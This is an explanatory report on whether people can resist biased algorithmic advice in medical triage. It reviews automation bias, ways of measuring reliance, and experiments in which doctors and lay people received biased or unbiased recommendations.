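# Whether people can resist biased algorithmic advice in medical triage

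## Triage, biased advice and how reliance is measured

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or expected benefit to decide whether, when and where they are treated. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival, general practices when they choose between a same-day and a routine appointment, and intensive care units when they have fewer beds than patients who need them. Software now advises staff on many of these decisions. Staff still make the final decision, so safety depends partly on how well they spot bad advice.

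### Sorting patients with and without software

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale dating from 1998. Level I is for the most critically ill patients and level V for those who need the least care. A triage nurse takes the patient's vital signs, judges how dangerous the condition looks and how many kinds of resources (blood tests, scans, intravenous drugs) it will require, and assigns a level. Under-triage means ranking a patient as less urgent than the condition warrants, which delays treatment. Over-triage means ranking a patient as more urgent than the condition warrants, which ties up staff and beds that others may need.

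Nurses over-triage and under-triage patients even without software. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the triage level assigned at each of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California with the treatment the patient then received. By that standard, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%. The standard is strict because it uses information that nurses don't have when a patient arrives. Unadjusted rates calculated from the paper's counts also differ between groups. Under-triage rates were 4.0% for Black patients and 3.1% for non-Hispanic White patients, and over-triage rates were 34.6% and 26.0%, respectively. Differences in age or reason for visit may explain part of this, but the figures are a reason not to treat unaided triage as a neutral baseline.

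When intensive care is scarce, doctors have to ask which patient would gain more from a bed, and that is not always the sicker one. A patient whose survival depends on the bed has a stronger claim than one who would probably survive on an ordinary ward or one who would probably die even in intensive care. An estimate of survival can therefore decide who gets the bed. Plans for such shortages have often used the SOFA score, which adds up points for the failure of six organ systems. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes a respondent from an academic organisation who pointed to several studies in which the score mispredicted deaths among Black and White patients, in a pattern likely to divert resources away from Black patients. This is one respondent's summary of other people's work, but it describes the kind of error this report is about.

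A decision-support system is software that gives a recommendation, score or warning to a person who makes the decision. In triage it might display a suggested level beside the vital signs, a predicted chance of survival, or an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these tools for clinicians from symptom checkers, which advise patients directly, often without any clinician. Decision-support software applies patterns from many thousands of earlier patients to a decision that a nurse has to make in minutes, but it also repeats its errors at every bedside where a hospital installs it.

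Some of those errors are random. If a survival score is ten points too high for one patient and ten points too low for the next, the errors tend to cancel across patients, and a doctor who combines the score with an independent estimate of similar quality will usually get closer to the truth. Systematic bias is error in the same direction for a type of case or a group of patients. If the score is ten points too low for nearly everyone with chronic kidney disease, the errors don't cancel. Each piece of advice may still look reasonable, because 50% is a plausible estimate for a patient whose true chance of survival is 60%.

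### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The standard medical example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a widely used commercial product for ranking candidates for care-management programmes. Health systems in the United States run these programmes to give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the ranking is a form of triage by expected benefit. The researchers had the software's inputs and scores, which outsiders rarely get, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score went forward for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider it.

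The developers had left race out of the inputs and trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more to treat. But Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that American health care spends $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include barriers to access and lower trust in the health system. Even accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients'. At the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap in health, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

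At every level of the score, Black and White patients went on to cost roughly the same, so the score was well calibrated, meaning that its predictions matched what later happened in both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would therefore have cleared the model, because the fault lay in using cost as a proxy for need. This fault is usually called label bias, the label being the outcome that developers train a system to predict. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the 2019 case as a well-known instance.

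Human review did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random within each band of the score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness in each band. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed "a small part" of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% has a P value of 0.83, which is compatible with no correction at all. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement.

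Working with the manufacturer, the researchers changed the label the algorithm was trained to predict from future cost to an index that combined cost and health. The excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Methods for finding such faults have improved since. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, from 2025, describes one that its developers tried on the cost example with the records of only 1,024 patients. The 2019 product is no longer current, but any system that learns from what hospitals did for patients, instead of from how ill the patients were, can learn the same bias.

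### Automation bias, anchoring and reliance

Automation bias, a term from studies of aircraft cockpits, means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring, uses a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which the cue is "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the system suggests level IV for a man with what looks like indigestion, and the nurse sends him to the waiting room without reading the heart tracing that shows otherwise. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when nobody follows up a racing pulse and low blood pressure because the sepsis alarm has not sounded.

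Definitions of automation bias differ in ways that affect which errors count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, include discounting contradictory information in automation bias, while *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* counts a commission error only if the clinician already had such information. This condition is sensible because a nurse who follows a wrong suggestion when nothing on the chart contradicts it has made an error but can hardly be called biased. An experiment on automation bias therefore has to give participants access to the correcting evidence.

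Reassuring advice may be the most dangerous kind. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the tendency to stop looking for further evidence is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In triage, this would mean that ratings that are too low, which leave sick patients waiting, are also the least likely to get a second look.

Anchoring happens when a judgement stays too close to a value the person saw beforehand. A doctor reads a predicted survival chance of 30%, examines the patient carefully, finds several good signs and settles on 45%, but would have settled on 60% without seeing the prediction. She looked for other evidence but adjusted too little from the first number. A paramedic's guess over the radio could have the same effect. Automation bias and anchoring can leave identical entries in the patient's record, so a researcher can tell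 them apart only by knowing what the person looked at before deciding.

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe outcomes without specifying their cause. Over-reliance means following advice when one's own judgement would have been better, as when a nurse abandons a correct level II rating for the system's level III. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was better than one's own judgement, as when a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alarm after a run of false ones. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A department cannot achieve this by making its staff more suspicious of all advice, because people who reject everything avoid over-reliance but lose all the benefit of good advice.

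### Measuring how far advice moves people

Where the judgement is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A clinician who first puts a patient's survival at 60%, sees advice of 30% and ends at 45% has moved 15 of the 30 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. The weight falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if she overshoots it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close, because a shift of a point or two then produces a large weight.

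Moving toward the advice improved the clinician's estimate if the patient's true chance was 35% and worsened it if it was 62%, but the weight is the same in both cases. The weight does measure how much of a consistent error in the advice carries over into the final estimates. If the advice is *b* points too low for some group, and clinicians whose own estimates are right on average give it a weight of *w*, their final estimates for that group will be *w* × *b* points too low on average. With a weight of 0.5, advice that is 20 points too low leaves estimates 10 points too low on average, and averaging over more patients doesn't reduce the error.

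Many triage decisions assign patients to categories. For these, the basic tool for measuring reliance is a table showing whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. In an invented example, nurses sort 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent. For each patient, they record a first judgement, see the advice, and then record a final judgement. The advice is right for 900 patients and wrong for 100.

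| | Final decision follows the advice | Final decision rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900) | 828 | 72 |
| Advice wrong (100) | 58 | 42 |

The upper right cell shows under-reliance, the 72 patients for whom the nurses rejected good advice. Counting all 58 patients in the lower left cell as over-reliance would overstate it. Suppose that in 30 of those cases the nurse's first judgement was already wrong and matched the advice, while in the other 28 she changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one after seeing the advice. Only those 28 cases, called harmful switches, show that the advice did harm.

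A study that does not record people's judgements before they see the advice cannot tell whether the advice changed any one person's decision, so it needs a comparison group that works without the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* used such a group and found that correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Recording a first judgement gives more detailed data, but asking for one may make people think harder than they would on a normal shift.

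### The choice of denominator

The harmful-switch rate depends heavily on what the researcher divides by. In the invented example, the nurses made 28 harmful switches and 108 helpful ones, from a wrong first judgement to a right final one. Dividing the harmful switches by all 136 switches gives a rate of about 21%. The nurses were right at first in 70 of the 100 cases with wrong advice, and dividing by those 70 cases gives 40%.

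| Harmful switches as a share of | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |
| Cases in which the nurse changed her mind | 28 of 136 | 20.6% |
| Cases with wrong advice | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Cases with wrong advice and a right first judgement | 28 of 70 | 40% |

From the same results, a vendor could truthfully report a rate of automation bias below 3% and a critic a rate of 40%, because the rate depends on the denominator. The share of all cases is useful to a hospital that wants to know how much harm to expect, but it falls whenever the software improves, even if the nurses are as easy to mislead as before. The share of changed minds can rise when nurses reject good advice. If they had refused every helpful switch, they would have served their patients worse, and the rate would have risen to 100% on the same 28 errors. To measure whether people can resist bad advice,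 the right denominator is the cases with wrong advice, preferably only those in which the person began with the right answer and could be led away from it.

Pooling can also hide large effects in real data. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a supposed AI product gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Their average over all 40 images was about 62%, which doesn't show how far accuracy fell when the suggestion was wrong.

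### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Alamoudi and colleagues list measures that compare groups of patients, which none of the rates above does. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in each group, so that urgent Black and White patients are equally likely to be rated urgent. Equalised odds also requires the same false-positive rate. A service might, for instance, review the system whenever sensitivity differs by more than 5% between groups. The choice of measure matters because calibration and equalised odds cannot both hold outside special cases such as perfect prediction, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. Where a nurse can correct the software, the gap should be measured in the nurse's final decisions.

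Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 invented patients speak little of the nurses' language, and that the software handles their descriptions of symptoms badly. It is wrong for 50 of them and for 50 of the other 900. In both groups, the nurses start out right at the same rates as before, give up a right answer in 40% of the cases where wrong advice contradicts it, and accept 60% of needed corrections.

| | Right before advice | Right after advice |
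|---|---|---|
| Patients with little of the language (100) | 75 (75%) | 67 (67%) |
| All other patients (900) | 715 (79%) | 803 (89%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 790 (79%) | 870 (87%) |

Overall accuracy rises by eight points, and most evaluations would count the system a success. But accuracy for the smaller group falls by eight points, and the gap between the groups grows from about 4 points to about 22. This happens even if no nurse is prejudiced. A manager who cared only about the average would have reason to forbid nurses from overruling the system, since that would raise overall accuracy to 90%, even though accuracy in the smaller group would drop to 50%.

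Robustness to bias requires that final decisions for the affected group be no worse than they would have been without the advice, even if the average is good. In the example, the nurses made 14 harmful switches and 6 helpful ones in that group. To meet the requirement while accepting good advice as readily as before, they could make at most 6 harmful switches in the 35 cases where they began with the right answer, about 17% instead of 40%. General caution would not achieve this, because it would reduce the helpful switches as well. The nurses would have to recognise which advice was wrong within a group that makes up a tenth of their patients, when the same software is right nine times out of ten.

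## Experiments in which people triage with an algorithm's advice

In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether people can correct consistently wrong advice in triage and keep the bias out of the final decisions. Participants sorted patients during a simulated pandemic with the help of an artificial agent, a program that supplied information about each patient and gave advice. The advice was sound in one condition and biased in the other.

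They call the study exploratory and write that people "may not be sufficiently in control to correct the agent's bias". The paper's abstract does not identify which patients the agent disfavoured, and it gives no sample size or effect size, so it is unclear how large the problem is.

The experiment appears to have grown out of a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, van der Stigchel's *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021). The thesis makes the same comparison between a biased and an unbiased agent, and its three supervisors co-wrote the later paper. The thesis abstract states more firmly that participants "were not resilient" to the bias. If both works use the same data, the journal article's weaker wording is safer to rely on.

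According to the thesis, the agent gave no explanations. Participants therefore had to find the bias by comparing its advice with their own view of each patient and noticing that the errors kept going in the same direction. The result applies to people who receive advice without explanations. Participants might have done better if the agent had listed the factors behind each recommendation.

Comparing people advised by a biased agent with people advised by an unbiased one shows whether the bias affected their final decisions. It doesn't show what they would have decided without advice, which matters if they already share some of the agent's bias. Finding that out requires a group that gets no advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* included such a group in a simpler classification task, and *Just Following AI Orders* included one in simulated mental-health emergencies.

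### Inside the pandemic simulation

Van der Stigchel also helped to develop a pandemic simulation with a team that worked mainly at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. The participant plays a doctor in an emergency unit. One side of the screen lists the patients waiting for a decision, and the other shows a plan of the hospital. The participant can open a patient's file to see their age, profession and marital status, as well as the severity of their symptoms and their general fitness. The participant then sends the patient home without care, to a general ward for moderate care, or to intensive care.

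There are too few beds for everyone who needs one, and the researchers arranged the order of arrivals so that patients would compete for the last bed on the ward or in intensive care. Patients receive no care while they wait, and their condition worsens. A simple formula updates each patient's health based on symptoms, fitness and assigned care until the patient recovers or dies. In the advice condition, the agent recommends one of three destinations and shows the patient's chance of survival at each.

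Van der Waa and colleagues tested this in November 2020 with seven health professionals, three from hospitals and four who had done triage as volunteers. They first sorted 16 patients alone and then another 16 with an algorithm's advice, thinking aloud both times. In interviews afterwards, they said that they took advice that matched their decision as confirmation, and many treated conflicting advice as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

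The advice the professionals deferred to came from ten people without medical expertise. The researchers had asked them to assign care to each patient as if beds were unlimited, and the agent recommended their most frequent choice, or the next most frequent if no bed was free. The agent offered explanations, but most of the professionals felt too rushed to use them, and one skipped them because he thought the agent represented other doctors. Even so, the group reported adequate control over the process, and all seven judged that their decisions had complied with the guidelines and with their own values.

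The interviews contain only seven people's accounts of their own behaviour, and van der Waa and colleagues did not count how often the advice changed a decision. Still, the interviews suggest that a biased agent could sway an experienced and attentive person, because someone who believes the advice sums up the judgement of many colleagues has a good reason to defer to it.

People's sense of control also seems to be a poor guide to how much control they have. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar simulation, run in February 2021 with 21 participants from outside medicine. Each participant sorted patients alone, with advice, and by dividing the patients with an agent. In a further round, the agent handled every patient, following values that the participant had stated beforehand. Participants' ratings of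 their own control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, although in the last one they made no decisions about individual patients. With so few participants, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, asking hospital staff whether they feel in charge would reveal little about whether they are correcting the software.

Sound advice seems to have helped in the same experiment. A medical expert judged that participants followed the ethical guidelines more often with an adviser than alone, and more of their simulated patients survived. Van den Bosch and colleagues had warned participants that the advice might contain errors. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because every participant worked alone in the first round and received advice only later.

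### Measuring bias when beds run out

Scarce beds make the simulation more realistic but bias harder to measure. As van den Bosch and colleagues point out, each decision changes the situation for later patients. Their simulation had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. A participant who fills the third intensive care bed early cannot admit a sicker patient later, whatever the agent recommends, but one who has kept a bed free can. After a few patients, two participants in the same experimental condition no longer face the same decisions.

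Some participants also planned ahead by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, contrary to the guidelines. They expected the patient to survive there and wanted to keep an intensive care bed free for someone worse off. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that this strategy improved compliance across the whole group of patients.

When beds are limited, it is harder to test whether people resist biased advice. For example, an algorithm might rate patients over 60 too low and recommend the ward for a 70-year-old woman who needs intensive care. A participant who follows the advice may have accepted the bias, or may be saving the bed for someone else. If the participant sends her to intensive care instead, they may have noticed the error, or they may have a spare bed and nobody else waiting. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give every participant the same number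 of free beds at each decision, or record a first choice before the algorithm gives its advice. Either step would make the task less like a real shift, where earlier choices limit later ones.

The small number of patients is also a problem. If four of 16 patients belong to the group that the agent disfavours, a participant has four chances to notice a pattern, and the ward will be full for some of them. Failing to notice a bias in such a short round is weak evidence that the same person would miss it over hundreds of patients.

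### Doctors' estimates of survival before and after advice

Numerical estimates avoid the problem of limited beds, because judging one patient's chance of survival doesn't affect the next patient's. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna each assessed 59 critically ill patients, using anonymised paper records of real ward patients from the same hospital. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, looked at the record again and gave a final estimate. The doctor then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had made beds scarce. Each doctor had up to four hours for the whole task.

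The doctors believed they were working with two independent artificial intelligence systems, one of which explained its estimates. In fact, both showed the same estimate for each patient, which the researchers had set in advance. Each doctor saw a given patient's estimate either with or without an explanation, at random.

The median weight of advice was 0.33, and the median shift was four percentage points. The weight was zero in 30% of cases, and its median in the remaining cases was 0.5. Laxar and colleagues conclude that doctors either dismissed the advice or moved halfway towards it.

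Experience made no clear difference to the weight doctors gave the advice. The median weight was 0.37 for doctors still in training and 0.25 for fully qualified ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33). The weight also stayed roughly level over the session, although the median time spent fell from 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last.

The software influenced the doctors even though their trust in it was limited. At the end of the session, their median rating of overall trust was 4 out of 10, and when asked whether they had distrusted it in some cases, 30 of the 32 answered above 5 out of 10. They also had a fair idea of how much it had influenced them, since their own ratings of its influence correlated strongly with their measured weights (r = 0.81). But this awareness is of limited use to a doctor who cannot tell whether the advice moved the estimate in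 the right direction.

A shift of four points can matter because the decision about a bed depended steeply on the final estimate. In the statistical model fitted by Laxar and colleagues, patients had a 5% chance of admission when doctors put their chance of survival at about 30%, a 50% chance at about 51%, and a 95% chance at about 71%. Lowering an estimate from 51% by four points would lower the chance of admission from 50% to about 36%.

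The same curve gives a rough idea of what a biased system might do. If software understated survival by 20 points for some group, and doctors gave it a weight of 0.33, their estimates would be between six and seven points too low. For a patient at the midpoint, the chance of an intensive care bed would fall from 50% to a little over 25%. It would fall much less for patients far from the midpoint, whose admission or refusal was already almost certain. This assumes that doctors would give the usual weight to advice with such a large error, and that lower estimates cause refusals rather than just accompany them.

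Laxar and colleagues did not classify the advice as right or wrong, so readers cannot tell how many shifts were harmful. No doctors reread the records without seeing advice. A second look can change an estimate by itself, and some of those changes will be toward the computer's figure by chance. The researchers also limited the weight to between 0 and 1, so movement away from the advice could not produce a negative weight. The true effect of the advice may therefore be somewhat smaller than a weight of 0.33 suggests.

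The explanation affected the trust doctors later reported in the systems more than it affected their estimates. Doctors gave the advice a median weight of 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.115). The researchers had expected an explanation to make the advice more persuasive. When Laxar and colleagues contacted the doctors again in February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, those who remembered the systems rated their trust at 7 out of 10 for the one with explanations and 4 for the other.

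The explanation shown to the doctors was a chart that mixed real and fictional influences on survival, with randomly generated values. Some doctors questioned its contents. The chart held no information about how the estimate was produced, so it could not have helped anyone tell good estimates from bad ones. The experiment provides little evidence about honest explanations, but it shows that a meaningless one can leave a good impression.

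### Lay people deciding where to seek care

In self-triage, people without medical training decide whether symptoms call for an ambulance, a doctor's appointment or rest at home. They know less than a nurse but are under less pressure, since choosing a doctor's appointment doesn't visibly take it from somebody else. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Germany each read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose one of three levels of urgency, saw advice from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again.

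| Share of correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor, but not emergencies | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Cases suitable for self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada improved participants' choices, but ChatGPT did not. Neither tool's apparently large gain in emergencies was statistically significant, and each group had only 22 such cases. The difference between the tools comes from the mild cases. At first, participants were very cautious and recognised fewer than one in six of the cases that could safely be treated at home. Ada nearly tripled that share, while ChatGPT halved it.

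Each participant saw a single case, so nobody could notice a repeated error. The ChatGPT group still shows how a one-sided error can get past human reviewers. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's answer, 39 chose a more urgent level and 11 a less urgent one. If its answers leaned toward caution, participants had little reason to object because they leaned the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* warns that professionals may similarly adopt advice selectively when it fits their existing beliefs and stereotypes.

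Confusion may also have played a part. Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 other people while they used the tools, and several chose more urgent care because the answers contradicted what they had believed or listed too many possible illnesses. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms were not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. A lay person at home can sensibly resolve such a conflict by seeing a doctor, but a doctor with one intensive care bed left cannot resolve every disagreement with the software by giving the patient more care.

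Participants whose first answer was correct often kept it after receiving wrong advice. In the Ada group, 21 of 29 (72%) did so, and in the ChatGPT group, 22 of 36 (61%) did. The harmful-switch rates, with the strictest denominator, were therefore 28% and 39%. These rates are imprecise because the cases are so few. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share who kept their answer runs from about 54% to 85% for Ada and from about 45% to 75% for ChatGPT. Kopka and colleagues write that people ignored incorrect advice especially when it came from ChatGPT, but by their own percentages people ignored it more often when it came from Ada.

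Some of the paper's other counts are inconsistent. Kopka and colleagues report that 63 of 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first and received correct advice switched to the right answer. But if 53.2% of the group's 301 members were right at first, only about 141 could have been wrong. For ChatGPT, they report the corresponding share as 57% (38 of 52), but 38 of 52 is 73%. The overall accuracy figures agree with the breakdown by type of case, so the main result looks sound, but the figures on who accepted or resisted advice need to be checked against the raw data.

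People who are unsure of themselves may be easier to sway. In *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making*, Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked 49 lay people to rate the urgency of described symptoms from 0 to 100, before and after talking to a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether the chatbot's manner was rational or empathic had no significant effect on how far participants moved their ratings toward its advice, but those with less confidence in their decisions moved them further. On average, the advice brought ratings closer to the correct level of urgency.

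Moving further when unsure is a good habit if the adviser knows more, which may be why it helped here, but a weakness if the adviser errs on the cases that people find difficult. Gomez and colleagues did not control whether the chatbot's advice was right, so their experiment cannot separate the two situations. They also calculated the weight from the size of each movement, ignoring its direction, so a participant who moved away from the advice still received a positive weight.

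### How close these tasks come to real triage

The simulations reproduced several of the pressures of real triage. People had to decide quickly on limited information, and in the hospital tasks they knew that giving one patient a bed could leave another without one. The seven professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study rated the realism of the scenario and the information at about 76 out of 100 on average, and gave the time pressure and shortages a similar score. Two thought patients arrived too fast.

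The most obvious limitation of these experiments is that the participants never saw a patient. The doctors in Laxar and colleagues' study worked from paper records, and the other participants from short descriptions or on-screen files. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* notes that clinicians also draw on how a patient looks and behaves, and that much of this never reaches the electronic record. A nurse who sees that a man is grey and sweating has a reason to doubt a reassuring score, and the software may not have that information. Without such evidence, participants lose one of the best ways to catch an error, so the experiments may overstate how much staff depend on advice.

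Other omissions probably have the opposite effect, making the experiments understate how often staff follow bad advice. The participants knew that researchers were watching their decisions, and they used the software for a few hours at most. Nurses use the same system for months, amid interruptions, and see it give mostly good advice, which could make them less inclined to check it. Kopka and colleagues' participants earned a six-cent bonus for a correct final answer, whereas a doctor who overrules the software may have to defend that choice if the patient dies.

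A realistic test would also need a realistic bias. When a simulated file contains only a few facts about each patient, an attentive person could look for an unfair pattern such as a preference for married patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines a less visible bias in language models that rate the severity of emergency patients. It focuses on details that act as proxies, such as type of insurance for social position or arrival by ambulance for access to care. Some details shifted the severity rating regardless of what they meant in context. A nurse checking whether the software treated women or older patients unfairly would have no particular reason to compare patients who came by ambulance with those who walked in.

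## Advice that disadvantages a group of patients

Advice biased by race and religion influenced decisions in the experiment on mental-health emergencies mentioned in the previous section. This kind of bias ought to be easier to catch than bias that depends on how a patient arrived, since nurses know that people can be treated unfairly because of their race, religion or sex. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without medical expertise, and gave some of them the biased advice.

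### Medical help or the police

Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. For each call, they chose whether to send medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. The wrong choice can be dangerous either way, since a violent patient can injure a medical crew and police can endanger a sick man. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

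One group decided without advice. The other four saw output from either a biased or an unbiased language model, shown as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Participants in the flag groups saw no flag when the model's output was medical help. The researchers made the biased model by giving GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, extra training on only 2,000 short sentences. It then suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

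Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means participants were equally likely to call the police for both kinds of caller, and a ratio above 1 means they were more likely to do so for African-American or Muslim men.

| | No advice | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
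| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

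Only the biased recommendations produced a significant disparity. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police for 30% of Caucasian callers would call them for about 40% of African-American callers in the same condition. Clinical training gave no clear protection, and the disparities remained after Adam and colleagues controlled for participants' race, gender and attitudes toward policing.

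People often stereotype Black and Muslim men as violent, but participants showed no significant bias against either group when they received no advice or saw unbiased recommendations. The disparity therefore came from the bias in the advice, rather than from existing prejudice or from receiving advice at all.

A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the groups differ. In a rough direct comparison based on the published intervals, the difference between biased recommendations and no advice is larger than chance would readily explain in three of the four rows. The exception is non-experts' decisions about African-American men (P about 0.13).

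The participants who received no advice may also have been less fair than they appeared. The summaries stated race explicitly, and one explained that the man had taken no drugs or alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that these descriptions did not. Participants who guessed that the study was about discrimination could also have taken extra care to be fair, although any such care did not keep those who saw biased recommendations from being influenced by them.

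### Whether flags led to better judgement

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people free enough to correct a model's mistakes. Their figures on how closely participants followed the model suggest a less favorable explanation for at least some of the result. The next table shows the factor by which the odds of calling the police rose when the model advised it, where 1 means the advice had no effect.

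| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Flags had no significant effect on non-experts, whether or not the model was biased. Non-experts avoided the bias by making little use of the advice, so they would also have missed the benefit of a good model. It is unknown whether their decisions got better or worse overall, because Adam and colleagues compared how different callers were treated and did not score individual choices as right or wrong.

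The clinicians' results are more encouraging, because they followed the unbiased flags to some extent and ignored the biased ones, as they would if they were relying on the advice appropriately. But the difference is borderline (P about 0.05 by the same rough method), and clinicians may not have been responding to the bias itself. Adam and colleagues suggest that, because the biased model advised calling the police more often overall, clinicians may have found that many calls unreasonable. They would then have noticed that there were too many flags without noticing whom they were about. Clinicians would not have this clue if a model flagged one group too often and another too rarely.

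The evidence that flags work better than recommendations is also uneven. In a direct comparison of the two biased conditions, the disparity against Muslim men was smaller with flags, among both clinicians (P about 0.03) and non-experts (P about 0.003). For African-American men, the difference could more easily be due to chance (P about 0.25 for clinicians and 0.07 for non-experts).

In triage, the direction of the error may matter more than any of the factors above. The biased model in the experiment raised unnecessary flags, which a sceptical reader can dismiss. Software that ranks a group of patients too low would leave out flags they need, so a nurse would see no warning to question. The experiment did not test whether descriptive wording helps when flags are missing.

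### The same good advice for two patients

A randomised trial of chest-pain triage is closer to everyday medical work. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors in the United States watched a video of a retired patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a walk. Half saw a White man play the patient and half saw a Black woman, using the same script. The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after getting help from OpenAI's GPT-4. For two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they put their own questions to the model.

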